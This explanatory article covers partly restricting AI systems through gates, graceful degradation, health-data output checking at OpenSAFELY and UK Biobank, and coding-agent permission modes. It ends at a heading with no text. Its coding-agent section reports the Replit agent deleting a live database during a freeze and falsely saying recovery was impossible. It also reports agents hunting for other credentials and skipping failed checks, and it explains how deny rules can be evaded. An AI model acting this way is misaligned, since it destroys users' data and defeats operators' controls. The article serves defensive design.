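# Partly restricting AI systems: allowing advice while blocking consequential actions

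## What it means to restrict an AI system in part

Partly restricting an AI system means blocking some of the things it can do while allowing others. An operator might restrict a system after it makes a mistake, or from the first day because nobody has yet shown that it can work unsupervised.

A public health agency might use an AI system to read hospital admission records, count influenza cases by region, draft a weekly bulletin and post it on the agency's website. The agency can remove each of these abilities separately, because reading requires an account on the hospital database, counting requires permission to run queries, drafting requires a language model, and posting requires the website password. If the agency cancels the password, the system still reads, counts and drafts, and a member of staff decides whether to post the bulletin. If it turns off the drafting, staff get a table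 of totals and write the text themselves. If it closes the database account, ordinary software can count the cases and the AI system can draft from the totals without receiving any patient's record.

The model is the same in all of these arrangements. A capability is something a deployed system can do given its model, tools, data access and permissions. The last three are outside the model, so the operator can change them without retraining it.

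### Advice, actions and gates

Most partial restrictions separate advisory output from consequential action. Advisory output, such as an analysis, draft, score or recommendation, changes nothing outside the system until someone acts on it. A consequential action changes a person's position, a record, a public statement or another system, or moves money. For example, an agency's draft is advisory until someone takes the consequential action of posting it.

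The line between advice and action is less clear when the information itself does the harm. If a draft that names patients is emailed to a contractor, their names have been disclosed, whatever anyone does next. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) allows for this in its scheme for adjusting what software agents (programs that choose their own steps and use tools) may do. The scheme does not automatically permit informational actions, and the control each one needs depends on whether it has effects such as disclosure or the use of resources.

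A gate is a check outside the model that an output or action must pass before it takes effect. The agency could use a small program that compares every figure in the draft bulletin with the query results and blocks posting to the website if any differ. The check has to be outside the model because a model that has miscounted may also generate a sentence confirming the count.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, tried this on the structural analysis of a segment of a wing spar, the main beam of a wing. Tan split the work into 17 units and decided for each one whether AI would take part and what would check the result. An AI system wrote the program that generates the part's geometry. The program had to pass 23 fixed checks before the analysis could use it, and it passed them all at the first attempt. Conventional engineering software then computed the stresses, and the numbers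 looked favourable. But the criteria also required evidence that the numbers had settled as the calculation's mesh became finer, and that evidence was insufficient. The analysis therefore did not meet the stress criteria, and the question was left for an engineer to judge.

This is a single demonstration run by its own author, so it is weak evidence of how often such gates catch real errors. Tan also points out that even a perfectly sound check cannot make up for a written specification that omits part of what people wanted. The agency's gate, for example, would pass a bulletin with correct figures under a misleading headline.

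Sometimes a gate cannot determine whether to allow an action, for instance because the database it compares against is offline. A gate that fails closed then blocks the action, while one that fails open lets it through. For a weekly bulletin, failing closed causes little more than a delay. The choice is harder when the blocked action would have protected someone.

A restriction can also allow some actions while blocking others. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a design in which control software normally tests each action on a digital twin, a simulation of the facility, before carrying it out. When the twin is unavailable, the software may still take a class of actions that the operator defined at deployment, namely those that do not increase power draw, move workloads or change routing. Other actions must wait until the twin is back.

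A system's safe state is the condition it should fall back to, which is not always inaction. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a heavy load. Stopping at once may create a new hazard, so the arm may first have to secure the object or reach a stable position. Similarly, if the agency's system halts halfway through replacing the tables on the website, the public sees two sets of figures that disagree. It would be better to restore last week's page, with its date clearly visible, and then stop.

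### Graceful degradation

Decades before today's AI, computer engineers asked what a damaged system should keep doing. Their answer was graceful degradation, in which a system moves to a planned, reduced service after a fault instead of failing or stopping altogether. The early work was about broken parts, and loss of assurance was added later as another reason to reduce service.

Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues (1962), in *D825*, described the Burroughs D825, a military command-and-control computer, after the first one had been tested. They had ruled out a single computer because the failure of any part would disable the whole system. The D825 had up to four identical computer modules, which shared all the memory, held in up to sixteen modules. When a module failed, the system continued working with those that remained, "perhaps at a reduced rate".

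Keeley (1967), in *An application-oriented multiprocessing system*, introduced the IBM 9020 as the computer for United States air traffic control. When an element malfunctioned, an error-analysis program identified it, and the system moved it out of the air traffic work and into a separate maintenance subsystem for diagnosis. A gracefully degrading machine keeps all its working units busy and reorganises when one fails, while a standby-sparing machine holds some in reserve. *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems* (Borgerson and Freitas, 1975) models how either kind could still crash, with running out of resources as one of four causes.

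Later definitions dropped the tie to hardware. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a degraded mode as one that still offers a subset of the services users need. Such modes range from slow, limited or emergency service to safe shutdown. However, *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, observes that classical safety engineering emphasises "fail-stop" behaviour, in which a system halts once conditions fall outside those for which engineers validated it.

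The analogy with hardware needs some care when what is lost is confidence in an AI system's output. The D825 usually signaled a faulty memory module by raising an interrupt when it could not reach a memory or found a parity error (a mismatch in a check digit stored with the data). But a language model that has started to miscount still produces a bulletin as fluent as last week's. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure without a warning signal an unsignaled failure, and such failures cause much of the difficulty with AI systems.

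Hardware engineers could also remove a faulty part and rely on the rest. When a D825 lost one computer module, the other three worked as well as before. The agency cannot do this if a single model does the counting, drafting and posting. If it blocks the posting, the remaining drafts are as doubtful as they were before. The restriction changes how far an error gets before a person or a gate has a chance to stop it, but it does not change the error rate. The reduced service is therefore only as safe as the checking done by whoever receives it, which was not true of a slower D825.

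Avižienis and colleagues' account of dependence describes partial restriction better than "removing the faulty part" does. They treat dependence as a matter of degree, from total dependence to complete independence. When there is reason to believe that one system is not dependable enough for another that relies on it, they list three remedies: improve the first system, reduce the second one's dependence on it, or add some means of tolerating its failures. Taking away the website password reduces dependence, while adding a gate is a way of tolerating failures. The agency can do either without knowing what is wrong with the model, which is useful because it often won't know.

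Confidence in a system can also disappear when the system itself has not changed. Shajari describes a trading agent that its owner has tested and authorised to trade by itself, based on assumptions about volatility, liquidity and the quality of market data. Then a severe disruption hits the market. The model, strategy and passwords are unchanged, and the old test results are still valid but no longer apply to current conditions. Shajari's scheme treats validity and applicability as separate properties of evidence and counts only evidence that has both. When less evidence applies, the scheme reduces the agent's authority, perhaps limiting it to smaller positions, trades that need a person's approval, or recommendations only.

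Shajari tested the scheme with scripted scenarios against a simulated broker. The tests show that the software can behave as designed in one setting, but not that a real firm would notice in time that its evidence had stopped applying, which seems the harder part of the problem.

### What "advisory only" can mean

An operator who calls a system advisory only has not fully described the restriction. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over from a person into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. In the bulletin system, reading the records belongs to the first stage, counting to the second and posting to the fourth. Drafting belongs largely to the third, because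 the draft settles what the agency would tell the public and whether it would issue a warning.

A system that stops after the second stage is advisory, and so is one that stops after the third. In the first arrangement, staff open a table showing that admissions in the north have risen by 40% in a month, and they have to work out what that calls for. In the second they open a finished warning to residents of the north, with a button to approve it. Nothing reaches the public without a person in either case. But in the second arrangement the person can complete the task simply by agreeing, which leaves more room for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. (Experimenters have compared the stages on this point.)

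Tan draws a similar distinction between two arrangements in which a human makes the final decision. In one, AI gives advice and an authorised person produces the deliverable. In the other, AI produces the deliverable and an authorised person accepts or rejects it.

Scores are hard to classify. A number between 0 and 100 that ranks regions by risk is analysis as long as staff weigh it with other factors. If the agency adopts a rule of issuing a warning whenever the number passes 70, the score in effect determines the decision, even though the software has not changed.

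### Where the line can go, and when it applies

The stages describe how far the system's role in the work extends. An operator separately chooses where to apply restrictions, and can limit the system's input data, the tools it can use, its outputs, or the legal effect of what it produces.

| Where the line falls | In the bulletin system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data going in | The system receives regional totals and no patient records | It cannot notice that a total is wrong, because it has nothing to compare it with |
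| Tools | The system has no password for the website | Another tool, such as a browser with a saved login, reaches the same page |
| Outputs going out | A gate compares the draft's figures with the query results | The gate misses whatever its designers did not think to specify |
| Legal effect | The text becomes an official bulletin only when the chief medical officer signs it | The officer signs without reading |

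Withholding data protects it however badly the model behaves, because a system cannot leak a record it never received. Limits on tools apply the old security principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. A restriction on legal effect differs from the other three because it can leave the system technically able to do everything it did before and change only the legal status of the result. It therefore depends on people and institutions to enforce it. Operators can combine these restrictions, and a tool restriction backed by an output gate is less likely to fail than either alone.

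The remaining choice is when the restriction applies. A standing restriction always applies; for example, the agency's system never receives patients' names. A triggered restriction starts when a stated event or loss of evidence occurs; for example, the agency suspends the website password when a spot check finds a wrong total. A triggered restriction preserves the system's full use until then, but unlike a standing restriction, it depends on a detector. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a detector can fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure.

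A triggered restriction may also take effect when some actions are already under way. Shajari deals with this by giving each change in an agent's authority a new version number. Suppose a trading order is approved under version 41 and joins a queue. Before it leaves the queue, the agent's trading limit is cut because of new evidence, and the version number changes to 42. A program that checked authority only at approval would still submit this order and everything else in the queue. A gate at the last point before the order takes effect compares the two version numbers and rejects the order.

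Restoration is the return of a withheld capability once the system has met stated conditions. *Physical AI* requires evidence that whatever caused the reduced mode has been resolved, and the passing of time is not enough. If the agency stopped automatic posting because of a wrong total, finding the faulty query and recomputing the past year's bulletins would be much stronger evidence than three weeks without incident. In Shajari's scheme, authority can also grow when new evidence supports it, but never beyond a limit that the agent's owner has set separately.

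## Patient records: totals may leave, raw records may not

Someone who wants to know how many people in a region have asthma needs a total, not the records behind it. OpenSAFELY, a research platform for the records of family doctors (GPs) in England, lets researchers run a wide range of statistical analyses on the records without browsing them. Two people must check a result before a researcher can take it away.

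In this example, the platform restricts a researcher rather than an AI system. But most of its controls do not depend on who or what wrote the analysis code, so they would restrict an AI system in much the same way.

The Bennett Institute, the University of Oxford group behind OpenSAFELY, says earlier attempts to copy health records into a central database and distribute them caused such concern that 3 million people opted out of research. With OpenSAFELY, the records stay in the data centres of TPP and EMIS, the main companies that supply GPs with record software, and researchers' programs run there.

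### One study, from code to publication

Suppose a researcher wants to count the people with asthma in each region of England who went into hospital last winter. NHS England, which is responsible for the service, must first approve her study. She then writes one piece of code to pick out the patients and another, in an ordinary language such as Python or R, to produce the tables. She does this on her own computer with dummy data, randomly generated records that stand in for the real ones. If her program counts the same admission twice, she can find the mistake without seeing any patient's record.

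When the program works, she puts it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and submits it to the platform, which runs it automatically on the real records and logs every step. Anyone can follow the job on a public dashboard.

OpenSAFELY's *Security* sets out four levels of data, each with its own permissions. The first level holds the GP records, and the second adds other sources such as hospital admissions and deaths. The third holds the dataset for a particular study, typically with one row per patient. The fourth holds only aggregated results and log files, and researchers can open no other level. But staff at the software companies and a small number of platform developers can access patient-level data to maintain the system.

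She views her results at the fourth level through a tool called Airlock. At this point she can see the results but not the raw records, and she may not pass the results on. OpenSAFELY's *Policies for Researchers* forbids her to read an unreleased figure aloud to a colleague, copy it onto paper, share her screen or let someone look over her shoulder.

The platform enforces the first restriction technically, because her account cannot reach the records. The second is only partly technical. She cannot move a file out herself, but no software can stop her from reading out a number, so OpenSAFELY relies on training and a signed agreement to prevent that. This seems reasonable, since she could read out only aggregates.

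If the researcher wants the tables for a paper, she removes anything that might identify a patient and fills in a form explaining what each file shows. Two checkers then examine the files. They have passed an exam in this work and, like the researcher, have no direct access to the raw data. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* lists the three grades they can give each file: approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. Both checkers must approve a file before it leaves.

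Released files go to a website that only people with the right role can open, and the researcher can share them in confidence with close collaborators. Before she can publish the finished paper, NHS England must approve it, mainly to check that it matches the purpose she gave in her application. The approval covers only that version, so she must ask again to publish a later iteration of the analysis.

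The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) describes a framework that many British research environments use to organise such controls: safe projects, safe people, safe data, safe settings and safe outputs. In the asthma study, NHS England's approval covers the project and the researcher's training covers the people. Replacing names with codes makes the data safer, the data centre is the setting, and the checkers deal with the outputs. Each part addresses a separate risk, so a secure setting does not make up for an unsuitable project.

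It is hard to say how often the checkers block a release. The Bennett Institute reports that they have dealt with most requests in under seven days and that most checks take less than 30 minutes. It also says that many of the outputs researchers view in Airlock never leave, but this includes files that nobody asked to release. It does not give the share of files in each grade. The process looks careful, but outsiders cannot measure how well it works without that breakdown and some count of the disclosures the checkers missed.

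OpenSAFELY has also changed what researchers submit so that people can check it. It limits file types, file sizes and the number of rows in a table. It discourages web pages because they can contain embedded code that a checker would struggle to inspect. At first it wanted researchers to request only finished charts, to release as little data as possible. It now encourages them to request the underlying table, which may contain more data but is easier to check. They can then redraw a chart from the table without another review.

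### Small counts, rounding and differencing

The checkers mostly apply simple rules about numbers. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* requires researchers to remove any count of 7 or fewer and then round the remaining counts to the nearest 5. Without the first step, a table might show that one person in an age group has heart disease, and a neighbour could guess who it is. Row and column totals need the same care, because if only one cell is missing, a reader can work it out by subtracting the other cells from the total.

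OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023) raised the threshold from 5 to 7 because of how it interacted with rounding. Under the old rule, researchers removed counts up to 5 and rounded the rest to the nearest 5, so a published 5 could only have been a 6 or a 7. With the threshold at 7, the smallest published number is 10, which could stand for anything from 8 to 12, and every larger published number also has five possible values.

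These thresholds are conventions, and other environments set different ones. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* prohibits any output with a count below 10, including zero. OpenSAFELY generally allows zeros but advises caution, since a zero can reveal something about everybody in a group. For rates, where it may matter whether a number is really zero, it also offers a different method that leaves 0 unchanged, rounds 1 to 6 to 3, rounds 7 to 12 to 9, and so on.

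Rounding mainly prevents differencing, which means subtracting one published figure from another to learn about the people who are in one group but not the other. Suppose one table covers everyone in an age group and lists 20 patients, 12 of them with heart disease. Another covers only the men and lists 19 patients, 11 of them with heart disease. Subtracting the second table from the first reveals that the one patient who isn't a man has heart disease.

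| | Patients, exact | With heart disease, exact | Patients, rounded | With heart disease, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| Men only | 19 | 11 | 20 | 10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A reader can tell from the exact figures that the group contains one woman and that she has heart disease. After rounding, the two tables are identical, so subtracting one from the other reveals neither fact.

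All the exact counts are above 7, so a checker who looked at either table alone would find no small numbers. The disclosure appears only when someone combines the two. The checker therefore has to consider what a reader could work out from the new table together with everything already released, including tables from other studies.

Nobody can do that fully by hand because, as OpenSAFELY acknowledges, checkers cannot consider all existing public information or foresee every later release. OpenSAFELY originally recommended rounding counts only where a checker saw a particular risk, such as the same report repeated each month. It extended the recommendation to all counts as more projects studied overlapping groups of patients. Rounding all counts adds a little error to every table, but OpenSAFELY has found that this makes little difference to most research on so many patients. The rounding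 also means checkers do not have to compare each table with every other.

Rounding does not remove the risk completely. If the exact counts had been 13 and 12, the published ones would have been 15 and 10. Someone who knew from elsewhere that the group contained exactly one woman would know that the exact counts could differ by at most one. Only 13 and 12 fit, so she would be exposed again. One in five pairs of neighbouring counts falls across a rounding boundary like this.

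OpenSAFELY claims only that rounding "broadly protects" against such inferences, so it has another safeguard for near-identical studies. A researcher who wants to rerun an analysis with one extra diagnosis code may have to wait until enough patients have moved between practices to blur the comparison. This safeguard would matter more if an automated system could submit thousands of slight variations on a question, because the system could search for pairs of results that reveal something about individual patients despite the rounding.

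### Foresight: a secure room and a disputed purpose

The Foresight project, which researchers announced in May 2025, trained a generative AI model on patients' records. NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) describes a pilot study of the model. It uses past medical events to predict the next one, such as a hospital admission, a heart attack or a new diagnosis, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The team built it on Llama 2, an openly available language model from Meta, as Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*.

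The training took place inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, which is separate from OpenSAFELY. The data covered about 57 million people and over 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The records were de-identified, so they contained no names or other direct identifiers. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but could not see the data or the model. Only approved researchers could use the records, and both the records and the trained model stayed inside the environment.

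NHS England nevertheless paused the project within a month of the announcement. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported that the objection came from a joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (the doctors' trade union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (the GPs' professional body). The committee said nobody had told it that GP data collected for COVID-19 research had been used to train the model. It had already written to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*.

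The committee's complaint was about how the records were used, not about a leak. A secure environment controls who can access the data and what can leave, but it cannot ensure that each use fits the purpose for which GPs shared the data. An analyst could count COVID-19 admissions or run a model that predicts heart attacks on the same records, under the same controls. In the Five Safes framework, the dispute was about the project, while the controls that NHS England emphasised were mostly about the setting.

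The project was arguably within bounds. NHS England describes its aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic", and says that an approval process involving members of the public came first. But the same account says the team hopes to expand Foresight beyond COVID-19 research, and most people would not think of a general predictor of medical events as COVID-19 research. The objectors did not oppose all research on GP records. The Bennett Institute names the same joint committee among the bodies whose trust OpenSAFELY has earned.

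The project does not appear to have restarted. NHS England's account, last edited in July 2025, describes it as "currently paused", and neither NHS England nor the researchers seem to have announced a resumption since. The team released a research paper in 2026, which medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, discusses in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026). The group says the paper contains no results from the environment because the team had not asked for any to be checked before the pause, and it asks what the team's earlier public claims of success could have been based on.

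medConfidential also writes that the project stopped "for breaking the rules". That is a campaigner's description, and the investigation's report does not seem to be public, so whether the use was unlawful remains unsettled. A pause suits that uncertainty fairly well, since it stops further use of the data without deleting anything (data protection law gives individuals a comparable right, in some circumstances, to have their data stored but not otherwise used).

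### Why a trained model cannot leave like a table

Even if everyone had agreed that the use was permitted, the team could not have taken Foresight out the way the asthma researcher takes out her table. A checker can read her table and reject the file if a cell contains a 3. A model like Foresight is a file of billions of numbers, none of which stands for a patient or a diagnosis, so the checker cannot apply a rule like "remove anything up to 7" to it.

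The file may still contain information about individuals. Training adjusts its numbers until the model predicts the records well, and one way to predict an unusual medical history is to memorise it. Somebody who knew the first few events in a patient's history might enter them and receive the rest. Removing names before training does not prevent this, because the sequence of events can identify a person. medConfidential claims that such a model may embed patient data in a way that nobody can check. This is weaker than claiming that Foresight does reveal patients' histories, but a checker who cannot rule out that the file contains patient data has no basis for approving it.

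Differencing adds to the risk of releasing a model. A table contains a fixed set of figures, which a checker can compare with what is already public. Anyone with a copy of a model can ask it unlimited questions, including pairs that differ by one detail. Releasing the model therefore amounts to releasing every answer it could give, without anyone checking them.

OpenSAFELY is stricter than NHS England was. It bars researchers from running neural networks, large language models and other generative models on its records without exceptional permission, even if they do not plan to release the models. One reason it gives is that checking large volumes of material that could reveal patient information takes a great deal of labour. It also says that for some types of model there is no recognised way to evaluate the risk of disclosure in any setting. Even a risk calculator made with a permitted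 method, such as ordinary regression, may have to stay inside OpenSAFELY if its files are too large to check.

Besides privacy, OpenSAFELY's reasons for the policy include public trust and the waste of computing power on models that nobody could use outside the platform. It leaves some room for internal uses, such as matching similar patients, where neither the model nor its performance figures would leave the platform. It also invites researchers to propose methods for it to support and to explain how a checker might assess them.

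medConfidential suggests a different compromise: build and test the model inside the environment, work out what it has learned, and release the finding. Its example is the RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments, which found that the drug dexamethasone gave better outcomes and helped some groups of patients more than others. A checker can assess a sentence of that kind, and other doctors can challenge it. The proposal works if the valuable thing is a discovery about medicine. It works less well if the valuable thing is the model itself, used by a clinician to predict what will happen to the patient in front of them, because that use requires either a copy of the model or a stream of individual predictions to leave the room. No amount of care by the checkers resolves this, and it may be the main reason to settle a model's intended use before training it.

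### UK Biobank: results without a check

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, shows what can happen when researchers may remove results but nobody checks them. The case involves misuse of access by people, not AI. According to UK Biobank's oversight committee (2026), approved researchers could download de-identified data to their own computers from 2012, under a contract that required them to delete it afterwards. In 2024 the charity moved most of them to an online platform, where they could work with participants' records but were not supposed to download them. They could still download their results, and the charity did not check whether those files contained participants' records.

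In March 2026, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* observed that the platform was running "seemingly without output checking". The same month, the Guardian reported that researchers had accidentally posted participants' data on GitHub along with their code. One file covered the hospital diagnoses of more than 400,000 people, according to Geekweek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*. With a volunteer's consent, the journalists found a matching record using only the volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation. This is good evidence that removing names does not make such records anonymous, though a test on one person does not show how many others are identifiable.

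On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records. Ian Murray, the technology minister, told Parliament that at least one seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers (Murray 2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*). Alibaba, which owns the marketplace, removed the listings, and the government and UK Biobank believe that nobody bought the data.

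Nobody seems to have broken into the platform. In two of the three cases, the institutions said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account to export the data. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases the people involved modified the data before exporting it. The committee warns that it relied heavily on what the institutions told it and could verify little independently.

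A borrowed account on OpenSAFELY would have given the same person much less. They would have seen only the aggregated results of approved studies, not individual patients' records, and two checkers would have had to approve any file before it left. UK Biobank's researchers could both open participants' records and send files out, so the only safeguard against the records reaching the marketplace was a contract. The committee expects an output check to make a repeat impossible, but that seems too confident, because a person who can see the records could disguise them as results, and the check would then work only if the checker noticed.

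GP data, among the most sensitive data, was already under a narrower restriction. In 2025 UK Biobank, NHS England and the government had agreed that it would not be available through the platform until output checks existed.

UK Biobank responded much more broadly to the listings, banning the institutions involved and, at the government's request, closing the platform to everyone else. In *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, Collins, the charity's chief executive, dates the closure to 22 April and promises not to charge researchers for analyses it interrupted. More than 20,000 researchers lost access, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*.

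UK Biobank could in principle have blocked downloads and let researchers carry on analysing, which is how it planned to reopen. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, proposed that from September researchers could work on the platform but take nothing away. Manual checks with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and automated checks by early 2027. But the controls to stop every download outside an airlock were still being built months after the incident. UK Biobank seems to have had no reduced service to fall back on in April, so it had to choose between leaving downloads possible and shutting everything down.

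The reopening did not happen in September, and in the middle of that month a researcher asked on the charity's forum whether people could at least continue their analyses if downloads were impossible. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, outside experts first had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health data had to be satisfied, and each project and institution had to be meeting its obligations. By the time of SC Media's report, the experts had given their assurance, but the public bodies had not yet given final approval. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on 13 November that access would return in stages, with fuller vetting of researchers and institutions. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December to hear about the "staged reopening".

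Closing the platform did not affect the copies that researchers had downloaded before 2024, or later under the few exceptions. UK Biobank can only ask for those back. Its committee recommended requiring researchers to confirm that they have deleted data from finished projects, and auditing some of them. UK Biobank has also made deletion a condition of regaining access, and some researchers remain barred because they have not removed participants' data from their private code repositories.

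## Coding agents: drafting a change without being able to make it

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. If its commands can reach a company's live systems, it can also make the changes it drafts. Many coding agents have this combination of powers, which is similar to that of UK Biobank's researchers, who could both open participants' records and take files away.

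### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent more than a week building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from requests in plain English. On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the app's production database, which held its live data.

The agent was not supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported, from Lemkin's posts, that the project was in a "code and action freeze". SFist (2025) describes screenshots that also mention an instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them. Lemkin says he also gave eleven warnings in capital letters, but it is unclear what they covered. SaaStr's own account connects them to unauthorised code changes, while in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*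 (2025), he mentions them after a separate complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

None of these instructions changed what the agent could do. According to SaaStr, it had direct access to the production database throughout, because the test and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

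The agent then wrote that recovery was impossible because every version of the database was gone. This was false, and on 19 July Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback feature had worked after all. The next day he tried to set another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds.

Almost all of this account comes from Lemkin and his company, and The Stack points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The weakest evidence is the agent's widely reported explanation that it had "panicked". A language model can generate a plausible explanation without access to the real cause, and this agent was also wrong about the rollback.

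Masad replied on 20 July, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He promised to separate development databases, which programmers use for testing, from production ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separation soon became available in beta. By default, the agent could now work only on the development side. Masad also said Replit was giving the agent the recovery documentation it had lacked and working on a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

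The separation still leaves an agent one way to affect the live data. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies the structural changes from the development database to the production one, including any deleted tables and columns. If an agent deleted a column in development and the user published without noticing, the live column would disappear too. However, this can now happen only if the user publishes, and Replit offers a way to restore the production database to an earlier point in time.

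### Telling a model not to act, and removing its ability to act

An instruction such as "don't change anything" is text the model receives along with the rest of the conversation. It makes some outputs less likely, which is usually enough. But if the model generates a deletion command anyway, the database will carry it out, because only the model received the instruction. The database would reject the same command if the operator had withdrawn the agent's password.

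Replit's agent ran on Claude models made by Anthropic, according to The Stack. The documentation for Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, describes some controls that fall between telling an agent not to do something and taking away its password. In one mode, a second model called a classifier checks actions before they run. If the user has written "don't push" (that is, don't upload code to the shared copy), the classifier blocks pushes. But it rereads the conversation at every check to find that instruction, so the block may be lost if the message disappears when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a setting outside the conversation that blocks a given tool or command in every mode.

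Deny rules also have a weakness. They match commands as written, so a rule that blocks a deletion typed one way can miss the same deletion typed another way. According to the documentation, with one optional feature enabled, Claude can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in forms that the rules do not match.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, normally runs commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files they can change and whether they can reach the network. These limits apply even if nobody recognises the command. The cloud version also removes passwords and other secrets after setting up the working environment and before the agent starts.

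Withdrawing one credential may not be enough if the agent can find others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with a flag that skipped the check. An operator who wants to block an action therefore has to find every route to it, including unintended ones.

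### A proposal queue, step by step

A proposal queue lets an agent prepare a change to a live system without being able to make it. For example, an agent looking for duplicate accounts in a customer database could draft a change to the records but couldn't apply it.

1. The agent works on a copy of the database and has no password for the live one. It finds 14 duplicates and submits the exact deletion command, with the 14 account numbers in it.
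2. The queue saves the proposal where the agent cannot edit it and computes a fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character.
3. A person looks at the command, the accounts and the result of a trial run on the copy, and approves or rejects that fingerprint.
4. A separate program, which holds the live password and contains no language model, recomputes the fingerprint. It also checks that the 14 accounts have not changed since the approval, since approvals can go out of date.
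5. If everything matches, the program runs that command and no other. If anything differs, it fails closed.

Software teams already propose code changes through pull requests, which show every line a programmer wants to add or remove. A colleague reviews the request before the change joins the main version. OpenAI advises people to review Codex's suggestions like any other pull request.

The proposal has to be exact because a summary can hide the mistake. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent searched the shared server for branches whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A user asked to approve "delete old branches" would probably have agreed, but a list of the branches on the server would have given them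 a chance to object. Similarly, if a forced deletion command doesn't show what it would delete, Claude Code's classifier blocks it until the agent writes out the exact path.

The queue also fails if the agent can operate the approval step. Some teams have automation that deploys code whenever someone posts the comment "/deploy", so an agent with permission to comment could release its own work. By default, the classifier blocks such comments and prevents the agent from approving its own pull request.

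A proposed change can do harm before anyone approves it. Many teams run automated tests on every pull request as soon as it arrives. If the agent has edited a test script to send passwords to an outside address, the script will send them while the request is still waiting for a reviewer. The tests therefore need their own sandbox with no live passwords in it.

### Permission modes in Claude Code and Codex

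Both products let the user choose how much the agent may do without asking.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | Plan mode: the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan | Read-only: the agent reads files and answers questions, and needs approval for edits, commands and network use |
| Asking each time | Manual mode: the user approves most edits, commands and network requests | "Untrusted" setting: the agent edits files in its workspace but needs approval for commands outside a trusted set |
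| Free within one folder | Accept-edits mode: edits and common file commands in the project folder go ahead | Default preset: edits and commands in the workspace go ahead, and anything beyond it needs approval |
| Automatic with checks | Auto mode: the classifier reviews riskier actions | Auto-review: a second agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox |
| Few or no checks | Bypass mode | Full access |

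Plan mode resembles a proposal queue but gives a weaker guarantee. The user approves a description of the work, and then the same agent gains the ability to edit and starts. Unless the user also chooses to approve each edit, nothing checks the edits against the plan. In terminal sessions where the user has made bypass mode available, Claude Code does not block edits even during planning, and the agent is only instructed not to make them.

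In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's own rules first. Most reading and most edits inside the project folder then go ahead without review, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to justify a bad action, and the file contents so that hostile text cannot influence the decision. If the classifier fails to return a decision, Claude Code blocks the action, as Codex's Auto-review does when its review fails. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

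Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, and most interactive sessions now start in it.

### Why "read-only" is not harmless

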